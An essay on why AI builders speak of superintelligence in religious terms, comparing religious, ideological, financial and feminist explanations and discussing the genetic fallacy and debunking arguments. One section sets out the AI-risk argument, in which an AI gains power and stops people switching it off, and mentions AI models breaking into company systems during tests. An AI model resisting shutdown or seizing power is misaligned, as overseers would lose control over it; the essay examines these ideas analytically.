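Feminist critics are among several groups who have tried to explain why builders talk about superintelligence as if it were salvation. Some scholars of religion trace the talk to Christian hopes of heaven, while other critics trace it to a family of intellectual movements, or to the money AI companies need and the rivals they fear. Several of these explanations could be true at once, partly because they don't all explain the same thing. If a company built AGI for profit while its founder sincerely hoped never to die, profit would explain why the company built it, but not why the founder talked about it as salvation.

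### What Adam lost

Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, wrote a manifesto that keeps repeating "we believe". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the manifesto as a creed and notes a "prophetic tone" in talk of a coming age of intelligence.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that such echoes go beyond style and that modern inventors still want what medieval monks wanted. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes him as saying he meant this "literally and historically".

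Noble's argument starts from Genesis, where God makes Adam in his own image and gives him dominion over the earth. Christians believed that Adam lost much of this at the Fall. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena suggested that people could recover some of it through the practical arts, which made toolmaking a religious activity. Francis Bacon later made the recovery of Adam's dominion the purpose of science. Noble traces the idea through nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. In his account of AI, Descartes wanted to free the mind from the body, the mathematician George Boole thought that studying the mind brought people closer to God, and Moravec hoped to live on in a machine.

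Noble's account combines religion and gender, because he saw the exclusion of women as part of the religion. Trotter (1998), in a review of *The Religion of Technology*, explains why Noble thought the project of regaining Adam's perfection excluded women. Eve had never had that perfection, so she could not regain it, and as the cause of the Fall she could only get in the way. According to Kirkus Reviews, Noble argued in an earlier book, *A World Without Women*, that modern science came from colleges founded by a Church that prized celibacy, treated scholars as a kind of monk and shut women out.

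Noble's best evidence comes from the American space program. The first astronauts were devout Protestants, and Buzz Aldrin took communion on the moon. His evidence from AI is weaker. The historian Keith Thomas, writing in The New York Review of Books, points out that Noble admitted that most researchers on artificial life and intelligence were "professed agnostics or atheists". Thomas also accuses him of mistaking metaphors for beliefs. He says we could use the same method to conclude from the names Mercury, Saturn and Apollo that ancient gods still inspired NASA. Christian hopes also can't explain Soviet rockets or Japanese inventions.

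Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspects that Noble reversed cause and effect. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he argues that people wanted better tools anyway, and gave Christian reasons because their neighbors might otherwise have suspected them of magic. He notes that the horse collar and other inventions came before Joachim of Fiore, the twelfth-century prophet he treats as Noble's starting point. This is weaker evidence than he thinks, since Noble starts with Erigena, three centuries earlier. But his main objection also applies to feminist critics, because engineers in a culture that admires fathers and conquerors may describe their work in those terms whatever their motives.

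### A new body or none

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a narrower claim in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that God will transform people so they can live there. He finds all three in popular books by AI and robotics researchers, who are frustrated by the body and look forward to living as software in a virtual world. Zylinska similarly describes engineers offering the rescue people once expected from God.

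The pattern fits Moravec well except in one respect that matters to feminist critics. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci explains that the early Christian believer needed "a glorious new body" to live in the new world. Moravec's most advanced minds have no body. The wish to be rid of the body is closer to Plato's *Phaedo*, which is part of Genevieve Lloyd's history of reason and the feminine. Geraci's theory therefore explains the hope of a new world better than it explains the contempt for the body.

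Resemblances are also easy to find. Felix Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology* mentions that the computing pioneers John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky believed they were descended from Rabbi Löw of Prague, who in legend brought a clay man to life. A scholar of religion could cite this story as evidence, and so could a feminist critic, since the rabbi makes a man without a woman. But the legend is Jewish, so it is poor support for a theory about Christian monks.

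### Seven movements

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, look for a more recent source of this talk. Their acronym covers transhumanism and six movements that overlap with it. Extropians are libertarian transhumanists who want intelligence to expand without limit. Singularitarians expect a singularity, and cosmists hope that our descendants will spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalists, in the sense used here, belong to a community, formed largely online, that tries to reason better. Effective altruists try to do the most good by careful calculation, and longtermists believe that effects on the far future matter enormously.

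Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI inherited its values from eugenics, the attempt to breed better human beings. They list sexism among these inherited attitudes, along with racism, xenophobia, classism and ableism, so on their account gender is one part of a larger habit of ranking people.

There is evidence for the family tree. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, the biologist Julian Huxley wrote about transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The movements also share leading figures. Globaia lists Nick Bostrom in four of the seven and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the first institute devoted to superintelligence, in three.

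The theory predicts that believers would pay for AGI before it looked profitable, and some did. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Investments are harder to interpret. Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, but he also stood to profit from the $500 million his companies put into Anthropic. Some of the links are weak. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Elon Musk's company xAI, although the money went to a separate nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

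Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will transform the world and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan says a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but that doesn't make them one party. The comparison is fair, though a weaker version of Gebru and Torres's claim may still be true. Shared assumptions could explain why people who disagree about so much else agree that AGI is the most important thing to argue about.

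James Hughes, who directs a futurist institute, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, wrote another reply, which they discuss on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They call the theory a conspiracy theory and say that each of the movements has a progressive wing that its critics ignore. If they are right, we can infer little about a person's politics, including their views on women, from their transhumanism. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their suspicion of utopias to twentieth-century theology, which suggests that anyone who looks for religious ancestors can probably find some.

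### Who gains from the prophecy

Belief may explain the early gifts, but the sums are now far larger, and many investors presumably just want a return. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding. By the end of 2025 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which some estimates valued at $500 billion, according to O'Sullivan.

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise this kind of money and escape control. He notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. That date is close enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. The pattern is real, though it fits less well now that some developers say AGI has already arrived.

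O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said Altman had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes, "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit."

The episode shows that the investor had more power than the board. It is weaker evidence of what the employees wanted, because they may have been loyal to Altman, worried about their shares, or convinced that the mission needed him. O'Sullivan infers what the speakers intend from what their talk does, just as critics do when they infer womb envy from the word "child".

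Money also can't explain the talk that came before the large investments. Moravec imagined uploading in the 1980s, when nobody was offering billions for it. Money doesn't easily explain Yudkowsky either, because his proposal to halt AI research would ruin the companies. O'Sullivan can answer that warnings make the people who issue them look indispensable. This may be true of a chief executive, but it is much less plausible for someone who says that nobody should build superintelligence.

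Rivalry is a better explanation of why companies keep building. Each company can say that a less careful competitor will get there first, and American companies can say the same about China. In O'Sullivan's description, "speed becomes safety". A race like this doesn't require anyone to dream of immortality. Stalder thinks the chapter on the atomic bomb is Noble's weakest because the demands of the war left little room for other motives. If he is right, the builders' private hopes should matter less to whether AGI gets funded as competition intensifies.

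Some feminist critics would reply that rivalry is itself masculinist, since Zylinska criticizes a "competitive" masculinity. But companies also compete because they lose customers to better products. To use the race to build AGI as evidence for their reading, critics would have to show that leaders who reject masculinist ideals race less under the same pressure.

### Women who want the machine and men who don't

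The simplest evidence for the gender explanation is that men have dominated AI from the start, but this can't explain why AI's builders talk differently from other engineers. *Gender and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, planned a "10 man study" and listed 48 people interested in the subject, all men. Men also dominated other kinds of engineering, such as bridge and refrigerator design, but few people have described the products of those fields as the next stage of evolution.

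Women who share the builders' hopes are a harder test for the gender explanation. Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before starting her own AI company. The philosopher Hilary Greaves co-wrote one of the main defenses of longtermism. Natasha Vita-More wrote a transhumanist manifesto in 1983, five years before men founded the Extropy Institute. Women also work on the dangers of AI. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the four directors who voted to remove Altman. Both lost their seats, but so did Ilya Sutskever, one of the two men who voted with them, so their sex doesn't obviously explain the outcome.

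Pamela McCorduck is the most revealing case because she described her own motives. She called AI a "god-like" enterprise and "our reach for the transcendent", as quoted in The Frailest Thing, which a critic who didn't know the author might take as a typical masculine fantasy. In *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of her memoir *This Could Be Important*, she says that she may have loved AI partly because it would embarrass men. People had told her that women mustn't be too smart and that her most valuable asset was her typing speed. She reasoned that if a machine could think, intelligence was not men's property. She also hoped that machines would take over drudgery, and noted that women do more than their share of it. She later regretted imagining that algorithms would be free of sexism.

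Some men reject this picture of superintelligence entirely, including Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, whose sex and employer might both lead one to expect enthusiasm. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He compares it to James Lovelock's Gaia, a collective system that regulates itself, and thinks that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. This is close to Zylinska's view that relations come before individuals.

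These cases refute the claim that only men want to transcend human limits through AI. They don't show whether men want it more often, because that depends on how common the wish is in each sex. The claim about masculinist thinking could also still be true, since it isn't only about men.

That last defense is legitimate only if critics can recognize masculinist thinking by something other than a person's opinion of AI. If a critic says that McCorduck thinks in a masculinist way because she admires superintelligence, and that Weyl doesn't because he rejects it, then no man or woman could ever count against the theory. McCorduck does offer some separate evidence when she says that AI appealed to her "rational, cool, cerebral self", which sounds like the ideal of detachment. But she also enjoyed the thought that AI would take that ideal away from men. Her case gives the theory some support, but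 it doesn't show that she simply adopted men's values.

### Japan and China

Japan could help separate the effect of religion from that of gender. Men dominate its engineering too, but few Japanese people are Christian. If male dominance alone produced talk of transcendence, Japanese engineers should talk that way about as much as American engineers do. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* says that belief in uploading is widespread in Western discussions of AI, while other approaches are common in Japan. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, who credited Buddhism with the difference, because people who don't set humans apart from insects and rocks have no reason to resent a robot.

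Much of the evidence here is about robots, not superintelligence, so it gives the religious explanation less support than it seems to. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* cites a survey in which 92 percent of Koreans thought robots should have social roles, while 53 percent of Americans saw them as tools. Someone can welcome a robot in a nursing home and have no opinion about mind uploading. Japan also has an aging population and too few workers, which are practical reasons to like robots regardless of religion.

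The same article's claim that the apocalyptic story about AI "simply doesn't exist in Asia" goes too far. The Chinese researcher Zeng Yi warned the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in 2024 that he thought he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence. Son could have picked up the idea while studying in California, or found it useful for business because he invests heavily in AI.

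Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. Rivalry explains this easily, since a competitor can adopt a goal without sharing the hope of heaven that may have inspired it. Noble's account of monks explains it poorly, as does the history that some feminist critics rely on, which runs from the Pythagoreans through Christian Europe. These critics could point to China's own traditions of male authority, but they would then need to show that those traditions also treat the mind as male and the body as female.

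### How to tell the explanations apart

Some writers combine the causes. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* (In Trust) names "profits, power, and fantasies of transcendence", and Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) adds science fiction and charlatanism. There are probably several causes, but listing them doesn't show how much each one matters. The explanations do make different predictions.

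| Explanation | Who should talk most about transcendence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | People who grew up with Jewish or Christian ideas about the end of the world | Equally strong talk among people with little contact with those ideas |
| Ideology | Members of the seven movements, whether or not they profit | The same talk among people who never met the movements' ideas |
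| Money and rivalry | People who are raising funds or facing a competitor | The same talk in private, or from people whom it costs money |
| Masculinist thinking | Men and women who prize mastery, self-sufficiency and detachment | No link between those ideals and the wish for superintelligence |

Researchers could start by comparing what builders say to different audiences. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has reason to word it carefully. A speech to new recruits carries less risk, and founders don't expect outsiders to read their private messages, some of which have become public through lawsuits. If founders promise an end to death only when they need money, that would support O'Sullivan's explanation. Belief of some kind is more likely if they also write about it to old friends, though the messages might not show whether that belief came from a church,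 a movement or an ideal of manhood.

A survey could go further by asking AI researchers in the United States, Japan and China about their religious upbringing, the movements they belong to and the shares they own. It would measure how much they value mastery, self-sufficiency and detachment with questions that don't mention AI, and only then ask whether they want to upload their minds or see superintelligence replace humanity. Suppose the people who hated depending on others were the keenest on these ideas, among women as well as men, and even among Japanese researchers with no shares and no interest in any of the seven movements. None of the rival explanations would predict that. Critics would still have to show that people in Japan regard self-sufficiency as a male ideal. Otherwise they would have found a fantasy of independence that had little to do with gender.

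## Does explaining the builders' motives answer their arguments?

If a survey found that the AI researchers most enthusiastic about superintelligence were also the ones who most hated depending on other people, critics would have good evidence for their claim about motives. But the researchers could still be right that superintelligence is coming, or that it is dangerous, because people can believe something true for embarrassing reasons.

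The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term to a 1934 book by Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen, but people were tempted to reason this way long before then. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. The gods might really look like people, whatever led the Greeks to think so, even though the remark seems to discredit Greek religion.

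Judging ideas by their origin has sometimes been vicious. The Nazis condemned scientific theories of "Jewish origin", including those of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and fled to Istanbul, where he wrote a book that distinguished how someone came up with a theory from whether it is justified. Srinivasan thinks this distinction was probably a response to the Nazis.

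### "You say that because you are a man"

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for explaining why opponents are wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary thinker, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy realizes that he will never need to refute anyone again.

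Lewis also imagined a man who believes he has plenty of money in the bank. The belief may be wishful thinking, but nobody can tell by studying the man's wishes. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says the only way to find out is to "work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, psychology may then explain how the man made the mistake.

In Lewis's example, a woman makes the bad argument, which may reflect his own attitudes, but the father's claim about triangles is still true. Lewis's rule also allows most of what feminist critics do. Cohn attacked the assumptions behind limited nuclear war, and Zylinska disputed Bostrom's assumption that a mind could run on any suitable material, so both addressed some of the arguments themselves. A critic breaks the rule only by offering a psychological explanation in place of a counterargument.

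### Black holes and projection

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a similar objection to Ted Chiang's essay on Silicon Valley. Chiang had written that technology billionaires "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" when they imagined a ruthless AI. Alexander says that even with his own patients, he hesitates to conclude that they are projecting unless he knows them very well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must hate them herself, and then learn that the husband has been abusing the children.

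Alexander shows how easy the method is by applying it to black holes. In his parody, star physicists suck up university money that should go to the arts, so they imagine stars that suck up everything nearby. He calls this search for resemblances "a known bug in the human brain", because it produces a plausible story about anything. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2018) objects to a different step in Chiang's essay. He summarizes Chiang as arguing that capitalism is the only real danger because it exists and superintelligent AI does not, and calls the conclusion "a non sequitur".

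Alexander also objects that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out the modern argument for AI risk before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up, so it can't have come from Elon Musk's business habits. This is a good reply to Chiang, but it doesn't answer Stephen Cave. He traces the fear of AI to a much older belief that clever people should rule, which an Oxford philosopher could hold as easily as a billionaire.

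Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang. One commented that the essay was "really about capitalism, not AI" and never argued that AI was safe. Chiang invited the misreading by calling the imagined AI a "boogeyman", a word for something that doesn't exist. Another reader complained that Alexander had given no reason in the post to believe in the danger. Alexander had linked to his reasons elsewhere, but the reader was right that a bad argument against AI risk is not evidence that the risk is real.

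### When a cause does count against a belief

Some appeals to origin are perfectly good. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she realizes this, she should stop trusting the belief, because the coin has no connection to the truth. Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the general form of a debunking argument:

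- **Causal premise:** some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** that cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

Suppose a hundred futurists have read the same research and each predicts when medicine will defeat death. The 30-year-olds say it will take 50 years, the 50-year-olds say 30, and the 70-year-olds say 10. Each has picked the year they turn 80, when they could still hope to be alive. The research can't explain why the dates differ by age, but the wish to survive can. We should ignore all their dates, although medicine might still defeat death in 10 years.

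The causal premise is hard to establish. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have believed in relativity if he had been a more talented musician, because he might not have gone into physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A cause debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so completely that good evidence played no part. Kahane also cites a suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease first drew Marx to the subject, he may have later found good reasons for his view.

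A dread of death may have led Moravec to think about robots, but he based his forecast of their power on how much computing a retina does. A critic would have to show that the dread also influenced his calculations. That is possible, since people do invent reasons for what they already want to believe, but anyone could still check the figures.

A successful debunking argument shows that someone has no good reason for a belief, but, as Kahane stresses, it does not by itself show that the belief is false. So debunking could at most show that beliefs about superintelligence are unfounded, which is the weaker half of the truth claim, and only for people whose beliefs come from the motives in question.

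Amia Srinivasan, also a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that debunking arguments can do even this much against a determined opponent. She imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers indoctrinated her. She would answer that she bases her views on women's experiences, including her own, and on feminist theory. The critic would reply that this is a good way to form beliefs only if feminism is already right. So they can't agree on how she formed her belief until they settle whether feminism is right.

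Builders and their critics can get stuck in the same way when a critic says that an engineer believes in superintelligence because he wants to master nature, and the engineer says he believes in it because he has watched the models improve. We have to look at how much the models have improved to decide whether the engineer is responding to evidence, and Lewis would have told us to do that first.

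Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition, as they often do about values. That makes some of the builders' values better targets than their forecasts. Richard Sutton said people could choose to be proud if machines succeed them, and no experiment can show whether they should be. If a critic could prove that such pride came only from contempt for the body, little might be left to support it. But horror at being replaced has a suspicious origin too. Evolution favors animals that care about their own survival and their offspring's, so people would probably feel that horror whether or not being replaced was bad.

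### Which premise is masculine?

No single version of the argument for AI risk satisfies everyone. The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, complain of this in an essay answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that "there is no standard argument to respond to". A short version might go like this:

1. People will build AI that is far better than they are at making and carrying out plans.
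2. They won't be able to make sure that it has the goals they intended.
3. An AI with other goals would usually have reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.
4. An AI that capable could succeed.
5. So there is a serious risk that people will permanently lose control of their future.

Anyone who accepts the first four statements has to accept the fifth, or at least take it seriously, so a critic needs to cast doubt on one of the four.

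The first premise predicts what people will do, so their motives are direct evidence about it. However, the feminist reading makes the premise more likely, because if builders long to create life or escape death, they will probably keep going when the work becomes unprofitable or frightening. Salon (2024) argues that even the people who warn most loudly about AGI have done more than anyone to start and sustain the race to build it. It begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of this century. If Salon is right, neither ambition nor fear is likely to stop builders.

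Whether such machines are possible is a separate question from why people want to build them. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptic's talk, lists the premises of the case for superintelligence, including that computers can still get much smaller and faster. Engineers can test that premise without knowing the builders' motives.

The second premise is about training. Masculinity could matter here if colleagues mock employees who ask for more tests, as others mocked Cohn in her war game. But a company that shames cautious people is more likely to release an AI with the wrong goals, so this too would strengthen the argument for risk.

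Critics have a more promising objection to the third premise. They say it assumes a single-minded agent with nobody to look after. Whether they are right depends, as with the archive's AI and its off-switch, on what kinds of agents companies build and how those agents behave. The history of masculinity may have helped critics think of the objection, but they can't learn from it whether a particular model will accept being switched off.

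The critique of masculinist thinking could weaken the fourth premise most. People who have succeeded by being clever may overrate what cleverness can do. A superintelligent machine would still need electricity, spare parts and, at least at first, people willing to help it. These are good reasons to examine the premise closely, but refuting it would take evidence about how much an AI could achieve by stealing money, persuading people or breaking into computers. Clever men's pride is not evidence about that. AI models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests.

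### What a metaphor is worth as evidence

A critic might reply that birth imagery is still a warning sign, even if it refutes no premise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the arguments for AI risk are sound, and she learns that AI builders talk about their machines as children. How much this should change her estimate depends on how likely builders would be to talk this way if the arguments were sound, compared with if they weren't.

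Suppose a reader thinks the builders' arguments have a 50 percent chance of being sound. She also thinks builders are 80 percent likely to use birth imagery if the arguments are sound, and 90 percent likely if they aren't. Out of 200 imaginary worlds, the arguments are sound in 100, and builders use birth imagery in 80 of those. They also use it in 90 of the 100 worlds where the arguments are unsound. Birth imagery therefore appears in 170 worlds, and the arguments are sound in 80 of them. Learning that the builders use it lowers her probability that the arguments are sound from 50 percent to 80 ÷ 170, or about 47 percent.

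The two probabilities are invented, but there is a reason to keep them close together. Bomb-makers called their weapons babies, and the weapons worked. Teller announced a successful test with "It's a boy." If people use birth imagery about machines that work as well as about machines that don't, we learn little from it about which kind we have. To lower her belief that the arguments are sound from 50 percent to 10, the imagery would have to be nine times as likely when they are unsound as when they are sound.

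More examples don't help much, because the builders grew up with the same figures of speech and read one another's books. Once she has heard the first few call their machines children, she should expect the rest to do the same. If she treated ten builders' metaphors as independent evidence, each with the same probabilities, her belief would wrongly fall to about 24 percent.

### The Super-Frankenstein hoax

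Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose's hoax paper on AI, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, was one of 20 they wrote and sent to journals in gender studies and related fields. When the three went public in October 2018, journals had accepted seven of the papers, the three were still trying to publish another seven, and they had given up on six, according to their own account in Areo, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018). *Super-Frankenstein* was among those they were still trying to publish. *Feminist Theory* never accepted it.

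The paper appeared under the name of Stephanie Moore, who doesn't exist. It traces men's fear of AI to their own habit of ruling, and argues that builders are putting a masculine wish for control into their machines. It treats research on controlling AI as part of the problem, arguing that a machine people try to control will learn to control others. It recommends that researchers draw on feminist ideas about knowledge, and on empathy, which Victor Frankenstein failed to show his creature.

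The hoaxers wrongly say in their summary that the paper also recommends giving AI "control over humanity". The paper attacks a proposal of that kind, which Émile Torres made before becoming a critic of the AGI movement and co-writing *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Torres argued that a friendly superintelligence might have to govern the world. The fictitious Moore reasonably objects that such a ruler could make today's prejudices permanent.

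In its letter to Moore, which Boghossian and colleagues reproduce, the journal said that two experts had found the paper "a strong piece", and it asked only for cuts and formatting. The hoaxers told Areo's readers that an invitation to revise usually leads to publication. That may be true, but one line about length shows little of what the two experts thought of the argument.

The hoaxers drew a fairly careful conclusion. They said the project gave "excellent reasons to doubt the rigor of some of the scholarship" in these fields but didn't show academia to be corrupt. They also admitted they had been wrong to expect leading gender studies journals to publish obvious nonsense. Their early attempts failed, and they did better after they learned to imitate the fields' real work and cite the real literature.

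The main weakness of the hoaxers' method is that they had no control group, as critics pointed out in Times Higher Education's *The ‘grievance studies’ hoaxers are back, but should we listen?*. To show that these fields are unusually careless, they would have had to send equally bad papers to journals in other fields, such as economics and computer science. The hoaxers conceded that their study wasn't "particularly controlled". Critics also objected that they had deceived editors and reviewers, who worked on the papers in good faith. Another article in Times Higher Education questioned the hoaxers' boast that journals had invited them four times to review other people's papers, since a computer may have sent the invitations to everyone on a list.

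Some critics were more worried about the project's politics. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) wrote that it belonged to a "wider history of attacks" on the study of gender, sexuality and race, and Times Higher Education mentioned recent attacks on gender studies in Hungary. The hoax may well have helped people who wanted to close such departments. But neither its effects nor its associations show that the reviewers did their job well. The hoaxers expected people to call them bigots, and denied in advance that they were.

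The most important objection here comes from the psychologist Geoff Cole, who argues that what an author privately thinks has no bearing on whether the author's ideas are any good. *Why the “Hoax” Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated* (Cole, 2020) defends another paper from the project, which proposed "fat bodybuilding" as a sport. Cole was responding to the hoaxers' claim that the biggest difference between them and real scholars was that "we know we made things up". He had read the bodybuilding paper knowing it was a hoax, and had come to agree with many of the field's arguments.

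Cole goes too far if he means this to cover every paper in the project. One paper reported observations of dogs at dog parks in Portland, so readers needed to know that the author hadn't made them up. *Super-Frankenstein* reports no observations of its own, so readers can judge it as they would any other essay. Much of it is deliberately obscure, and it gives no reason to think that controlling a machine teaches the machine to dominate. A guide dog, for example, learns to obey without learning to give orders. But the paper does cite a real study in which software picked up human prejudices from text. Rejecting the whole paper because it was written as a joke would be the genetic fallacy.

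### When you have to take someone's word

Lewis's bank customer can settle the matter by doing the sum, but sometimes a bank won't show anyone its books. If the manager then tells you your money is safe, it is sensible to ask whether he has debts. He has given you no argument to refute, only his word, and knowing about his debts helps you judge how far to trust it.

Much of what the public hears about AI is testimony of this kind. When a company says that an unreleased model is safe enough, outsiders usually can't repeat its tests, so they have good reason to ask what the company would gain by being wrong, and to want independent investigators. By contrast, nobody needs to know Levent Alpöge's motives to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he announced in November 2026, because a computer has checked every step.

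A motive like money is more useful for correcting a builder's claims than a motive like womb envy. A company that wants to sell a model will probably understate its dangers, so we know which way to correct what it says. Masculinity is much harder to correct for. The critics say men both long for superintelligence and fear it will dominate them, and these feelings would push a man's estimate of the danger in opposite directions.

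Motives also matter when people have to act before they have conclusive evidence. Barnett and colleagues object that predictions of AI doom can't be tested. If so, readers have to rely partly on the forecasters' judgment and should ask what might bias it. They should ask the same about Barnett and colleagues, who would have to close their company if the predictions were right.

The speaker in the Idle Words talk goes further and defends judging some ideas from the outside. He argues that if people in robes came to your door with a clever argument that a UFO was about to arrive, you would be right to suspect a cult even if you couldn't find the mistake. He thinks belief in superintelligence has enough in common with a cult to deserve similar suspicion. This is a fair way to decide which strange arguments to read first, since nobody has time for all of them, but a less reliable way to decide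 which are true. In 2016, a prediction that an AI model would help prove the Riemann hypothesis within about ten years would also have sounded like a cult belief.

### What the talk does

Many feminist critics can answer the charge of Bulverism by pointing out that they never claimed the builders were wrong. Cohn refused to read motives from imagery at all, and Cave says only that his history makes the fear of AI "easier to understand". The charge fits Katrine Kielos-Marçal better, because she calls the fear of AI "just" patriarchy's fear of itself, which rules out the possibility that it is also justified.

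Srinivasan explains why someone might study the origin of an idea without caring whether it is true. Some thinkers, among them Friedrich Nietzsche and the feminist lawyer Catharine MacKinnon, ask instead what a way of thinking does and whose power it supports, and they may also want to replace it. Srinivasan gives the example of feminists who campaigned to make people see forced sex within marriage as rape. They wanted people to describe something familiar in a new way, so that wives could demand protection from it, more than they wanted to correct a factual error.

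The phrase "control problem", a common name for the problem of keeping a powerful AI safe, directs attention to how to make a machine obey more than to whom it should obey. The second question matters too, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous if a dictator owned it. Researchers who use the phrase may be right about everything they study and still study too narrow a set of questions. Critics who suggest a different name are making a claim about the phrase's effect, and proving that AI is dangerous doesn't answer that claim.

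Images may also affect whose concerns are heard. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) says that people concerned with AI safety, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have "steamrollered the public conversation" with talk of a godlike machine, monsters from horror fiction and an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Lawmakers who spend a hearing on these scenarios have less time for someone who lost a job to faulty software. Researchers could test this by tallying who testified at such hearings and what the lawmakers asked them.

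However, the complaint about attention depends partly on whether the warnings are true. Hinton and Bengio should get a great deal of attention if there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, and have had too much if there isn't. A critic who says that they crowd out more important subjects is assuming there is no such chance, and should be ready to defend that assumption.

### The critics' motives

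Critics have motives too. A scholar of masculinity has a professional interest in finding it, a journalist can win readers by mocking billionaires, and a writer whose income AI threatens has reason to hope that superintelligence is a fantasy. Pamela McCorduck admitted that she may have loved AI partly because it would embarrass men. These motives don't show that any of them is wrong. C. S. Lewis complained that Bulverists put an opponent's beliefs down to "causes and not reasons" but assume that their own rest on good arguments (quoted by a reader in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

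Kahane likewise argues that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. If fear of losing status explains why some men believe in an AI takeover, the wish to see those men humbled might explain why some critics don't. If both explanations were complete, neither group's belief would be justified, and the rest of us would still have to evaluate the four premises.

Feminist critics can reply that the two sides are not in the same position. Srinivasan thinks it matters who claims to see more clearly than others. She is troubled when powerful countries use the claim to justify invading weaker ones, but not when black women say that oppression has taught them things about society that others are liable to miss. This is a good reason to listen to people whom AI has already harmed. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic deepfake knows things about that harm that the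 engineers who built the software may not. But nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so neither the critics nor the builders can draw on such experience to predict what one would do.
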